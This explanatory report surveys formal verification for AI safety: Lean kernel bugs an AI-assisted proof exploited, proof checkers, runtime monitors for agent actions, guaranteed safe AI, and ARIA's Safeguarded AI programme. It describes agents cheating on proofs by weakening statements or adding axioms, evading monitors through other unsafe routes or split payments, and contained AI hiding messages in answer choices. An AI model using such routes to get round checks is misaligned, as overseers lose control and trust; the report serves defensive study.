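| Axiom listing | No unfinished proofs or unexpected axioms, even in earlier theorems | That no metaprogram tampered with the result |
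| Rechecking the stored proofs | Catches theorems that bypassed the kernel | That the stored files are well formed and the build did not compromise the computer |
| Comparator | Protects against deliberately malicious proofs and altered statements | The trusted statement, the sandbox, comparator itself and at least one of the kernels used |

Comparator builds a submission in a sandbox and compares the proved theorem with a trusted file. According to its entry on Reservoir, Lean's package directory, the user also supplies a list of permitted axioms and can switch on a second kernel. The sandbox protects the computer from the metaprograms, and the comparison protects the reader from altered notation. The manual now recommends comparator for every AI-written proof that nobody has reviewed. These measures support the reader's reply, because they defend against misuse of Lean's conveniences without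 removing them, but they can't help if every kernel that comparator runs accepts the same false proof.

### The Lean kernel bug of July 2026

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written in Lean with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. The file had no unfinished steps, and Lean accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the fault to Lean's developers.

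De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the fault to a programming mistake in how the kernel handled nested inductive types, not to Lean's logic. An inductive type is a data type built from smaller parts, and it is nested if its definition uses the type inside another one, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of trees. To handle these, the kernel generates an auxiliary type. In one unusual case, this step dropped part of the original definition before the kernel had checked it, so a nonsensical definition could pass.

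In normal use, the software in front of the kernel checks the same part and rejects the bad definition. Exploiting the bug required a metaprogram that passed the definition directly to the kernel, so proofs written in good faith were at little risk. But *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the fix's release note in the Lean Language Reference, acknowledges that a malicious author could have exploited the bug even against comparator.

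The developers proposed a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report and released it the same day. The kernel now checks the part it used to skip. Some people suggested restricting metaprograms as well, but de Moura rejected this because an attacker can bypass the software in front of the kernel in other ways, so the kernel itself has to reject bad definitions.

Most surprisingly, a second checker had also accepted the file. Nanoda, an independently written Lean kernel in Rust, did not have this bug, but the week-old version that Kumar used had a different one, which someone else had reported and the developers had already fixed. The expression that Lean's kernel never inspected happened to be one that that version of nanoda wrongly accepted. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report.

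A week before the Collatz fix, Lean's developers had fixed another soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched the kernel with an AI model specialised in cybersecurity and found several other mistakes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists five confirmed soundness bugs among the kernel's recent fixes, including Hulin's and the Collatz one. Two of the five affected people who used comparator with only the official kernel.

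*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) attributes the sudden run of bugs to AI models, which had become very good at finding them. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. In earlier trials, agents cheated more crudely, by adding forbidden assumptions or weakening a statement, and an axiom listing or a comparison with the original catches both. Still, a model that can find kernel bugs on request could also find them when it is stuck on a proof, so the lack of cases so far is only mildly reassuring.

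### Do more checkers help?

*Lean4Lean* (2024), a paper about another Lean checker, lists three ways to protect a proof checker: test it, write another one independently, or prove it correct. It describes testing as the weakest protection against soundness bugs, because these bugs usually occur in cases the developer never thought about.

Independent checkers work well against accidents, because unrelated bugs rarely let through the same faulty proof. They help less against an author who studies both checkers and writes a proof that exploits a bug in each, as in the Collatz file. A checker copied from the original design adds even less protection. Lean4lean closely follows Lean's kernel in how it handles inductive types, and it had the same bug.

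The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson doubts that second checkers are worth the trouble. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), published on 30 July, he writes that he knows of no case in which one caught an unsound proof that had passed the main kernel. Two days later, however, de Moura reported that nanoda caught all the bugs from Selsam's search. Because those bugs came from a deliberate search, they don't show how often a second checker would help in ordinary use, but they are the relevant kind for defence against an adversary.

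Paulson's other criticism, that Lean's kernel contains too much, is harder to answer. Provers in the family he prefers, such as HOL Light, start from a few basic rules and construct recursive data types and functions from them. The construction is laborious, but it happens outside the kernel, so a mistake in it can't introduce a contradiction. Lean's kernel handles these types directly, and the Collatz bug was in how it handled nested types. Paulson helped create Isabelle, a rival system, but he acknowledges that it has had soundness bugs too.

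Breitner's response to the bugs included a similar effort, a tool that constructs any of Lean's inductive types from five basic ones and proves that the results follow the expected rules. A checker that used such a tool would depend on much less code being correct.

### A checker with its own proof

The strongest defence against kernel bugs is to prove the checker correct. In October, De Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean includes such a checker, called con-leche. Claude wrote the checker and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. By the theorem, every collection of definitions and proofs that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning an interpretation that makes all of its statements true. No interpretation can make a contradiction true, so con-leche can never accept a proof of one.

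This guarantee assumes that set theory is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, set theory can't prove its own consistency, so some assumption has to go unproven. The guarantee also depends on Lean's official kernel, which checked the proof about the new kernel, con-leche. A bug in the official kernel could in principle have let through a bad proof. This is unlikely to happen by accident, but an AI system wrote the proof, and these checks are meant for AI systems because they might exploit such a bug deliberately.

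Con-leche is a compiled Lean program, so a fault in Lean's compiler or runtime could make it run incorrectly. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into Rust and proved in Lean that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. Rust has a different compiler and runtime, so it would take unrelated faults in both toolchains for a false proof to pass both checkers.

The protection takes little time on ordinary projects. Con-leche checks all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib in about 100 seconds and executes fewer instructions than the official kernel. One command now rechecks a project with the official kernel and four others inside a sandbox. Breitner reports that after an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, people used con-leche to check it.

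However, De Moura acknowledges that the current way of using outside checkers doesn't scale to the largest developments. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has over 13 million lines of Lean, and another project has over 50 million. Independent rechecking is therefore hardest for the proofs that people are least able to read.

### lean-zip and the runtime beneath it

A correct kernel guarantees a theorem about a program, but the program still has to run. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* tests what happens when it does. Its subject is lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is roughly:

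For every byte string d shorter than 1 gigabyte, decompress(compress(d)) = d.

This means compression never loses or alters data below that size. Other proofs cover parts of the process, such as the DEFLATE compression method and the checksum used to detect damaged files.

A Claude agent was given the code and told to look for bugs. All the theorems and documentation were removed first, so that the agent wouldn't be discouraged by seeing that the code had been verified. It ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours, using tools that detect memory errors, and wrote 48 attack files by hand based on known faults in other compression software. After 105,823,818 runs, it had found four inputs that caused crashes. These led to two bugs, neither of them in the verified code.

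The more serious bug was a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime requests n + 24 bytes of memory, because it needs 24 for its own records. A 64-bit machine integer can't exceed 2⁶⁴ − 1, so larger results wrap around, starting again from zero. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum should be 2⁶⁴ + 23, but it wraps to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes while the rest of the program treats the buffer as having room for n bytes, so data can overwrite the memory beyond those 23.

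No theorem about lean-zip could have revealed this, because Lean's proofs treat byte strings as mathematical objects and assume that the runtime stores them correctly. The bug was in every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026 and affected any program that let untrusted input determine the size of a request. A fix was pending when the article appeared.

The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, about which the agents had proved nothing. An archive records the size of each compressed file, and lean-zip used that number without checking it against the actual file. A tiny archive with an enormous recorded size could make the program run out of memory and crash. The article compares this to CompCert, where researchers who tested it with random C programs in 2011 found no bugs in the verified optimisation passes but did find some in the unverified front end.

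The proofs don't fully explain the verified code's clean record. The theorem above covers only data that lean-zip compressed itself, whereas an attacker can supply any file. Lean, like other memory-safe languages, already prevents most of the memory errors that the fuzzers were looking for. Claude, assessing the code without knowing about the proofs, attributed the clean record to the language. Fuzzing an unverified compression library in Lean or Rust in the same way would show how much the proofs added.

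*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a later bug, which Ilunga and his colleagues at the security firm Trail of Bits found in a low-level Lean function that extracts pieces of text. They used it to make Lean show its check marks beside a nonsensical few-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel's rules were sound, and the developers have repaired the function. The example is a good reason not to rely on check marks alone when the proof's author may be malicious.

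Several defences exist for this layer. Fuzzing suits runtimes well, as the lean-zip trial showed, because their faults are ordinary programming mistakes. Lean's strictest recheck also runs a copy of the kernel with a memory system that stops the program when it detects corruption, rather than letting it continue and give a wrong answer. Lean's developers want to verify parts of the compiler too. C already has a verified compiler, CompCert.

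### The hardware model

Even a proof about machine code, like those in the October trial on open-source libraries, relies on a mathematical description of the processor, which real chips don't always match. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses the same rows of memory repeatedly until electrical interference changes bits in neighbouring rows. A normal processor model assumes that memory changes only when an instruction writes to it, so a program proved safe in that model can still have its data corrupted.

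Dougherty and von Hippel describe the difficulty of deciding how many of the layers beneath a program a proof should cover. Adding the compiler, the chip and the physics of memory to the theorem makes its statement much longer, and people then have to review that statement instead of the code. Another option is to prove that the program works however the lower layer behaves. This gives a stronger theorem where it succeeds, but many properties depend on the lower layer's behaviour. For example, no program can keep a secret on a machine that may change any bit at any moment. In practice, people have to assume that memory keeps its contents and rely on hardware protections to make that assumption true.

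### Kevin Buzzard's four questions

In November 2026, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published a practical guide for anyone who hears that a theorem is correct because Lean checked it, the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He had in mind OpenAI's release the month before of 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. He recommends asking four questions about a Lean repository, especially if an AI system wrote it:

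1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

To show how the match can fail, Buzzard misstates Fermat's Last Theorem as follows: for all a, b, c and n in ℕ, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This looks right, and Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement. But ℕ includes zero in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. The correct version requires a, b and c to be positive. As with a postcondition that is too strict, people would soon notice this mistake because they could never prove the statement.

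Checking a theorem's statement can require checking thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that the proof succeeded. A wrong definition would probably have left a group off the list and made the theorem false. This kind of evidence is much weaker for software, where a bad specification is often easier to satisfy than a good one.

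Sometimes the Lean code proves a different theorem from the paper's main one. Around 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code have code that doesn't state the main theorem. In one paper, OpenAI claims to settle a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw "Lean code included" might assume it did.

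Some proofs are too large for an ordinary reader to compile. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he tried to compile it in a sandbox, in case the AI-written code deleted his files, and his computer ran out of memory. He refused to comment on the result until he had compiled it, which he eventually did on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

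Comparator and an axiom listing check whether the code proves the theorem as stated. Extra kernels can reveal bugs in the official one. Buzzard has no reason to think that OpenAI's proofs would fail any of these tests, but for many of the proofs, nobody had yet done all four.

A self-audit of the AI-written website with 26 Lean files addressed the same questions a week later. Six kernels accepted every file. Two files needed repairs because they no longer compiled with the newest version of Lean. Thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the Lean files prove, which was the most common fault and one that no kernel can detect.

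## Can formal checks govern what AI agents do, beyond the code they write?

An AI agent that pays invoices or answers customers' emails works mostly through actions, and there may be no finished program to prove correct. A runtime monitor can still check the actions by comparing each request with a written policy before the request reaches the bank or the mail server, then passing it on or refusing it.

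### A payment policy in Cedar

Cedar is an open-source language from Amazon for writing such policies, and Amazon uses it to control agents' tool calls in its cloud service. Each request names a principal (who is asking), an action, a resource (what the action affects) and a context (further facts, such as an amount). Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids something overrides every rule that permits it. Amazon's engineers proved both properties in Lean for a model of the language. Cedar rules contain no loops, so every decision finishes, and a solver can check whether a new version of a policy permits anything the old one refused.

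This policy is for an agent that pays suppliers:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"invoices",
  action == Action::"pay",
  resource in SupplierList::"approved"
)
when { context.amount > 0 && context.amount <= 1000 };
```

Suppose a printing firm is on the approved list. The policy then gives these decisions:

| Request | Decision |
|---|---|
| Pay the printer £800 | Allowed |
| Pay the printer £4,000 | Refused, because it is over the limit |
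| Pay an unlisted firm £800 | Refused, because no rule permits it |
| Pay the printer £800 five times | All five allowed |

For this to work, the monitor has to read the amount from the payment order itself, because the agent could misreport it. The monitor also has to be the only route to the bank. If the agent can find the bank password in a file, it can bypass the policy.

The last row shows the harmful sequence, in which every step was permitted but the agent paid out the £4,000 that the policy was meant to stop. Cedar evaluates each request separately and keeps no record of earlier ones, so the software around it would have to keep a running total and include it in the context. The condition could then become `context.paidToday + context.amount <= 1000`. The software must also update the total before Cedar evaluates the next request, or two simultaneous payments could both pass against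 the old total. Even then, the agent could pay out £4,000 at £800 a day over five days, because a rule can cover a harmful pattern only after someone has thought of it.

A monitor that can only refuse actions can block an unapproved payment, but it can't make the agent pay every invoice on time. An agent that does nothing breaks no prohibition, so a trial of a monitor has to measure how much useful work the agent still does.

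### Safety and usefulness in trials

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing safety rules for agents. Their main measure is the safe success rate:

SSR = (tasks completed correctly with every step obeying the rules) / (all tasks)

The most discouraging result comes from Dantas and colleagues' study of agents that carry out transactions with software tools. A monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The researchers call this loss the "verifier tax".

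A 94% block rate is less protective than it sounds when an agent keeps trying unsafe actions. If an agent tries ten in one task, and each has an independent 6% chance of getting through, at least one will get through 46% of the time. In the other 54%, the monitor prevents the harm, but the agent may still not have completed its task, such as refunding a customer.

In another study in the review, monitoring cut a household agent's unsafe actions by 65%. Each of these results rests on very little evidence. The reviewers gave the lowest certainty rating to seven of their nine main findings and expect further studies to produce substantially different figures.

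Nguyen reports a much better balance in *VerAct*. A language model proposes each action, and a conventional program checks it against constraints such as medication limits and financial thresholds. Over 28,080 episodes with four models, the system succeeded 80.1% of the time and never violated a constraint. Guardrails built from generated code achieved a success rate of only 15.4%. Having language models verify their own actions lowered performance by 41%, mostly because they confused the timing of events or made arithmetic mistakes.

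The absence of violations is expected from a checker that refuses every violation, and it covers only the constraints the checker knows. The 80.1% is more informative because it suggests that strict enforcement can leave an agent useful when the rules are numerical limits and prerequisites that software can track. The tasks and policies differed too much from those in the 5% study to credit the whole gap to Nguyen's design.

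Checking a complete plan could catch some unsafe sequences of actions that a step-by-step monitor misses. In *Guardian Angels in the Wild*, the model writes out its whole plan for an everyday task before acting. A simulator checks the plan, and an unsafe one triggers a limited number of repairs or a fail-safe response. A simulator that adds up payments would catch five payments of £800 at this stage. Frontier models did well on easy and medium scenarios but much worse on hard ones involving several devices. AI judges also overrated the plans in the hard cases, which is a good reason to rely on the simulator there. A plan that passes the check can still become unsafe if something changes while the agent carries it out.

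### When harmless tools combine

Suppose the invoice agent is also allowed to update suppliers' bank details, since firms sometimes change banks. It can replace the printer's account number with a stranger's and then pay the printer £800. The payment complies with the policy because the printer is an approved supplier and the amount is permitted, but the money goes to the stranger.

Von Hippel's *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* relates this problem to language-theoretic security (LangSec), which studies the security of parsers, the programs that read files and messages. As a data format gains features, the parser must do more computation for whoever wrote the file. With enough features, the format accidentally becomes a programming language. LangSec researchers call the features that make this possible "gadgets", and the machine that an attacker can program with them a "weird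 machine".

An agent may have tools that each look harmless, such as commands that fetch web pages, display manuals or print files. Von Hippel asks when permission to use a set of such tools adds up to a capability that nobody meant to grant. One possible threshold is Turing completeness, the ability to carry out any computation, but he thinks others may matter more for safety, such as the ability to communicate secretly with other agents.

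No procedure can determine, for every set of tools, whether an agent could use them to leak data. Suppose an agent's only tool runs a program P and, if P stops, posts a customer's file on a public website. The agent can leak the file exactly when P stops. A procedure that could always determine whether an agent's tools allow a leak could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved a similar result in 1976 about whether a user of a computer system can ever gain a particular permission.

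The question becomes decidable if the tools act on a system with a fixed, finite number of states. Suppose that only three yes-or-no facts matter:

- The agent has read the customer's file.
- A copy is in a shared folder.
- A copy is on the public website.

An agent might have one tool that reads a private file and another that saves what it has read to a folder, which a nightly job publishes to a website. Three facts describe the state of this system: whether the agent has read the file, whether the file's contents are in the folder, and whether they are on the website. Each is true or false, so there are 2³ = 8 states, and a computer can check all of them and find the path from file to website. Each added fact doubles the number of states, so 40 facts give about a trillion.

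A shortcut works when tools only make facts true and never depend on a fact being false. The computer starts with what is true now, applies every tool it can, adds the new facts and repeats until nothing changes. With n facts, at most n rounds can add anything. In this example, it finds the leak in three rounds.

A formal check on an agent's actions is only as complete as its description of the agent's tools. For example, the common web command `curl` can upload data as well as fetch pages, so a check that treated it only as a way to read websites would miss a leak through an upload.

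Von Hippel expects AI provers to settle many particular cases even though the general problem is undecidable. He also considers giving agents a restricted language in which every expressible action is safe, but thinks this is too limited and will be unnecessary once proofs are easy to produce. For an agent with five fixed tools for paying invoices, the restriction seems worthwhile because it makes the problem decidable.

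### Guaranteed safe AI

A monitor for payments needs to track only a few facts. Controlling a power grid or a drug pump safely requires predictions about how the physical world will respond. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes an approach with three components:

- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- **Safety specification:** a formal statement of which effects are acceptable.
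- **Verifier:** a program that checks a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model.

Since the world is uncertain, the proof often has to concern a probability:

P(harm in world model W, if system A is in control) ≤ ε

Here ε is the largest risk people are willing to accept. *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, an entry in an online review of safety research, describes two ways to use such proofs. People could extract trustworthy outputs, such as control software, from an AI system they don't trust. Or they could put a "gatekeeper" between themselves and a dangerous system. The gatekeeper, a runtime monitor with a world model, would let through only the actions it can prove safe.

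A small example shows how a proof can bound a probability. A pump is emptying a storage tank while it rains. Each minute, the level falls by one mark with probability 3/4 or rises by one mark with probability 1/4. The level starts at mark 4, the tank overflows at mark 10, and the job ends when the tank is empty.

Give each level x a danger score V(x) = 3ˣ⁻¹⁰. The score is 1 when the tank overflows and smaller at every lower level. The average score one minute later is

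¼ × 3V(x) + ¾ × V(x)/3 = V(x).

So the average score never rises. An overflow has a score of 1 and no score is negative, so if the chance of an overflow were greater than the starting score, the average would have risen. The starting score is V(4) = 3⁻⁶, or 1/729, so the chance of an overflow is at most about 0.14%.

A supermartingale is a quantity whose average never rises. In *Safeguarded AI*, the current thesis of a British research programme, Ammann lists supermartingales among the certificates that could prove a system safe. Finding such a quantity may be very hard for a real system, so Ammann proposes training neural networks to find one and having a checker confirm that its average never rises.

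### What if the world model is wrong?

The 0.14% bound applies to the tank in the model. If heavier rain makes the real level rise in 40% of minutes, the risk of an overflow is about 7.2%, more than fifty times the proved limit. The proof is correct, so rechecking it with another kernel would not reveal the problem.

Models of software can also be inaccurate, but engineers can compare them with the code. There is no source code to check a model of weather, patients or electricity customers against. A model can also leave something out entirely, such as a worker who closes the wrong valve. The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that its model of the world can be wrong or incomplete in these ways, and the objection gets stronger as the model has to cover more of the world.

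One reply is to put the uncertainty into the model, though this can make the guarantee too weak to use. Ammann wants world models to be able to express both ordinary chance and cases where nobody knows the right probability. In the tank example, the modeller could assume only that the level rises with a probability of at most 40%. The score V(x) = 1.5ˣ⁻¹⁰ then works for the whole range and proves that the risk is at most 8.8%. This guarantee still holds in the heavy rain, but it is much weaker. If the probability of a rise could be as high as 50%, the worst-case risk would be 40%, so no proof could give a lower limit.

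The other reply is to keep checking the model after deployment. Ammann describes software that compares incoming observations with the model and reports anomalies. She also describes control systems that combine a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, with a proof that covers all three together. In the tank example, the monitor could respond to several rises in a row by switching to a backup that opens an emergency drain. Monitoring helps only if the sensors measure the right thing and there is still time to act when the anomaly appears. It also can't protect people from harms that the specification leaves out, which raises the question of whether anyone can specify human values.

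These replies make the approach plausible for a tank, a pump or perhaps part of a power grid, where engineers already have good models and can add backups. They are much less convincing for an agent that interacts freely with people, because nobody can model how people will respond well enough to support a useful bound.

### SafePlanBench

Agustín Martinez Suñé and Tan Zhi Xuan, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out to test the approach at a small scale. Their Manifund proposal, *Seeking funding to develop and evaluate a new benchmark*, describes a system in which a language model translates ordinary instructions into PDDL, a formal language that defines each action by what must be true before it and what becomes true after it. A conventional planner then searches for a plan that reaches the goal without breaking any safety constraint. The PDDL description serves as the world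 model, the constraints as the specification, and the planner as the verifier.

Their benchmark, SafePlanBench, generates tasks for a simulated robot that moves between rooms and picks up or drops objects. The researchers can change the number of rooms, objects and constraints. They planned to compare their system with language models that plan on their own, and to test whether models break a constraint more often when it belongs to a class that is computationally harder to satisfy.

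Early results in the proposal suggest that the system stayed safe even under adversarial attacks and severe changes to its input. The project's later updates on Manifund give no benchmark scores. Martinez Suñé closed the project there because an ARIA grant had absorbed it, and wrote that SafePlanBench in its original form was "no longer the central focus". The work had moved towards certificates like the one for the tank, and led to a paper on proving that a controller trained by reinforcement learning obeys a specification in linear temporal logic. SafePlanBench therefore provides only preliminary support for the approach.

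Translation is the obvious weak point. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL had the right meaning. If a model leaves out that a bottle contains acid, the planner can satisfy every constraint and still send the robot to put the bottle in the kitchen. The newest models would probably do better, given how much they have improved at translating mathematics into Lean.

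### How the Safeguarded AI programme changed

The largest attempt to put guaranteed safe AI into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its first director was David Dalrymple, the lead author of the 2024 paper. ARIA originally planned to build a gatekeeper that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents, with quantitative guarantees like those expected of nuclear power and passenger aviation. In a later call for proposals, ARIA described a secure facility that would contain frontier AI and use it to produce narrower AI applications with proofs of safety. ARIA set aside £18 million for a single organisation to develop the machine learning. *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), a revision of ARIA's thesis, added ideas for international cooperation, such as joint working groups and shared funding.

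Dalrymple cancelled the machine-learning part in late 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that frontier models had improved faster than he expected. Many of the abilities ARIA had planned to fund now seemed likely to arrive anyway, and he thought he would probably have rejected every applicant. Nora Ammann has since replaced him as director. In version 2 of the thesis, from May 2026, she writes that the programme also changed direction because timely international agreement on using gatekeepers has become less likely.

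| | Original thesis (2024) | Version 2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Show that gatekeepers work and build agreement that powerful AI should run only behind them | Give AI agents tools for producing verified systems that make society more resilient |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one organisation | Cancelled, with the money moved to tools |
| Applications | Energy networks, clinical trials, telecommunications | Cybersecurity first, then systems that control physical processes |

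The programme still funds theory that could support the original vision. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists an Oxford project on certifying AI agents and a Birmingham project on supermartingale certificates. For tooling, Ammann describes a shared database where many agents could store models and proofs. The database could require a proof before accepting a change.

The newest funding is for cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for proposals, seeks three to six "blue teams" to build software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties, and an independent "red team" to attack it. The teams work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks for building and proving, one for attacks and one for review. Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall as a target, to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly communicate over the open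 internet.

ARIA pays for the attacks because it accepts that a specification may be incomplete, a threat model may omit real attacks, and a proof's assumptions may fail in use. There are no attack results yet. In early December 2026, ARIA was still promising on the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, to announce the successful applicants "in the coming months".

The move to cybersecurity also makes the world-model problem easier. ARIA argues that attacks made purely by sending bits to a computer have a bounded set of entry points, which people could in principle describe completely. This category excludes attacks that trick staff, compromise suppliers, exploit bad configuration or measure a chip's physical side effects. ARIA estimates that purely digital attacks account for 30% to 40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks. For these attacks, the world model is mainly a model of computers,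 which engineers can test against real machines.

In The Cognitive Revolution's 2026 interview *Alignment with Awakening*, Dalrymple says Safeguarded AI does not aim to prove that an AI system is safe. He compares unsafe AI to uranium, which people use while keeping it inside an engineered vessel. Only software and small neural networks with proofs would leave the vessel. The interview's introduction, written by the AI model Claude Fable 5, gives his estimate that 5% to 12% of GDP could eventually run on problems specified so tightly that a contained superintelligence could hide nothing in its answers.

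## How much of the alignment problem would this solve?

The alignment problem is to build AI systems whose goals and behaviour match what people want. Containing an AI system and checking its work doesn't change its goals, so it matters which problem a proof would solve. People often mix up three claims about proofs and AI safety. The first is that we could prove an AI system's values are good. The second is that we could prove its outputs are safe in specific ways, such as proving that a program never reveals a password. The third is that formally verified software makes society harder to damage, whether a person misuses a model or a model acts on its own.

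Quinn Dougherty, who writes a newsletter on formal methods and AI security, dismisses the claim about values as a caricature of his field, but defends using proofs to harden software and limit what an AI system can do. Von Hippel makes the claim about outputs in *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program*, arguing that if alignment fails altogether, people will still need to audit the work of useful but untrusted models. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) extends this claim to a system's effects on the world. Ammann now argues mainly for resilience. Miranda comes closest to the claim about values, because he thinks people could express mathematically most of what they care about.

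### Proving that a model has good values

Such a proof would need a formal definition of good values and a way to reason about the neural network itself.

Miranda sees no reason in principle to exempt feelings or relationships from the definition. He thinks some language is rich enough to describe what people mean by a relationship, not that a Lean file could replace one. Dougherty worries about what happens when a powerful system optimises for such a description. Suppose a care assistant is told to ensure that patients report no distress. It could comply by sedating them, and if sedation were banned, it could still discourage them from complaining. Both men could be right, since a perfect description might exist without anyone being able to find it. Miranda himself suspects that knowing what a human wants may be inseparable from being human.

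People also disagree about what they want. Ammann lists how to combine different groups' preferences fairly as one of the open problems of Safeguarded AI. If one town accepts a yearly blackout risk of 1 in 100 and another insists on 1 in 10,000, a proof can show that a grid controller meets either limit, but not which limit to use.

Reasoning about the network is at least as hard. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, calls model weights "completely intractable". He works with formal properties himself, as a maintainer of Hypothesis, a property-based testing library with about a million users. He points out that even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. A proof also can't treat those parameters as ordinary real numbers, because computers round their results. In standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic,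 for example, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ equals 0.

In 2024, Gross and colleagues tried to prove how accurately very small transformers, the type of network behind language models, find the largest number in a short list. Dougherty considers the outcome close to a negative result. The computation needed for the proofs grew almost with the cube of the network's width, so a network 100 times as wide would need nearly a million times as much. In a comment under Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, also doubts that direct verification is practical for transformers and proposes checking their outputs instead. The critics and the advocates therefore largely agree that nobody will soon prove that a frontier model's values are good.

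### Harm that nobody specified

Checking outputs avoids the need to analyze the network, but it depends on knowing which outputs are harmful. Von Hippel concedes that code can satisfy every stated requirement and still be dangerous, and that it might even contain text that harms the people who read it. He adapts a warning from older debates about confining a superintelligent AI: if you don't know what the AI is using to escape, it is probably using you. An AI could do this through influential research, because people act on it. He also worries that a chatbot's stored memory could hold hidden notes for an attack that unfolds over many conversations.

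One partial defence is to leave the AI system no choice of answer. Suppose a specification permits N answers, and the system can also decline to answer. Its response can then carry at most

log₂(N + 1) bits of hidden information.

If 1,023 designs are acceptable, the system can convey 10 bits of information by choosing one of them or refusing to answer. If only one is acceptable, it can convey a single bit, by answering or refusing. Ammann proposes asking for a proof that the answer is correct and unique, or at least limiting how much information the choice can carry.

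In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple gives the example of designing a protective mask. A design could meet the requirements for cost, weight and efficiency and still have a message engraved on its surface. People would therefore add perhaps 50 ranked tiebreakers, such as the smoothest shape and the most uniform curvature, until only one design remained.

Requiring a uniquely correct answer limits hidden messages, but such an answer can still do harm if the question is badly chosen. The pattern of refusals could also carry a hidden message of up to one bit per task, or one kilobyte over 8,000 tasks. Open-ended work such as research advice seldom has a single best answer.

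In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025), who works on alignment at the UK AI Security Institute, describes how a model could exploit its freedom to choose among good answers. Each piece of its advice might be reasonable, but the combined advice could steer researchers away from a promising direction or prepare a codebase for a later back door. Pfau suggests training models so that their choices among good answers look random to a limited set of tests. This would reduce a hidden aim's influence on those choices, but it is still a research idea rather than a working method.

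Much dangerous output, such as advice on making a weapon, is ordinary text rather than a program. How much harm the advice can do depends on the reader's knowledge, equipment and intentions. A formal rule could ban certain words, but a paraphrase would get past it. The critic Andrew Dickson describes a similar difficulty with misinformation, where a genuine photograph can mislead people if someone presents it out of context.

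Von Hippel points to work on the French legal code as a sign that formal methods can reach beyond programming, but he doesn't expect them to cover every task. Ammann thinks guaranteed safe AI is a poor fit for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for safety to be specified formally. Formal checks can still control who may use a model or guard the equipment someone would need to follow its advice, but neither kind of check can determine whether the advice is dangerous.

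### Does the physical world resist specification?

A check on equipment has to describe part of the physical world, and Dickson argues that strong guarantees about the physical world are out of reach in the near term. He says proofs apply to symbols and rules, not to machines in use. For example, engineers used formal verification on a computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars. This ruled out certain design errors in the computer but proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software faults. Perfect software would therefore have cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

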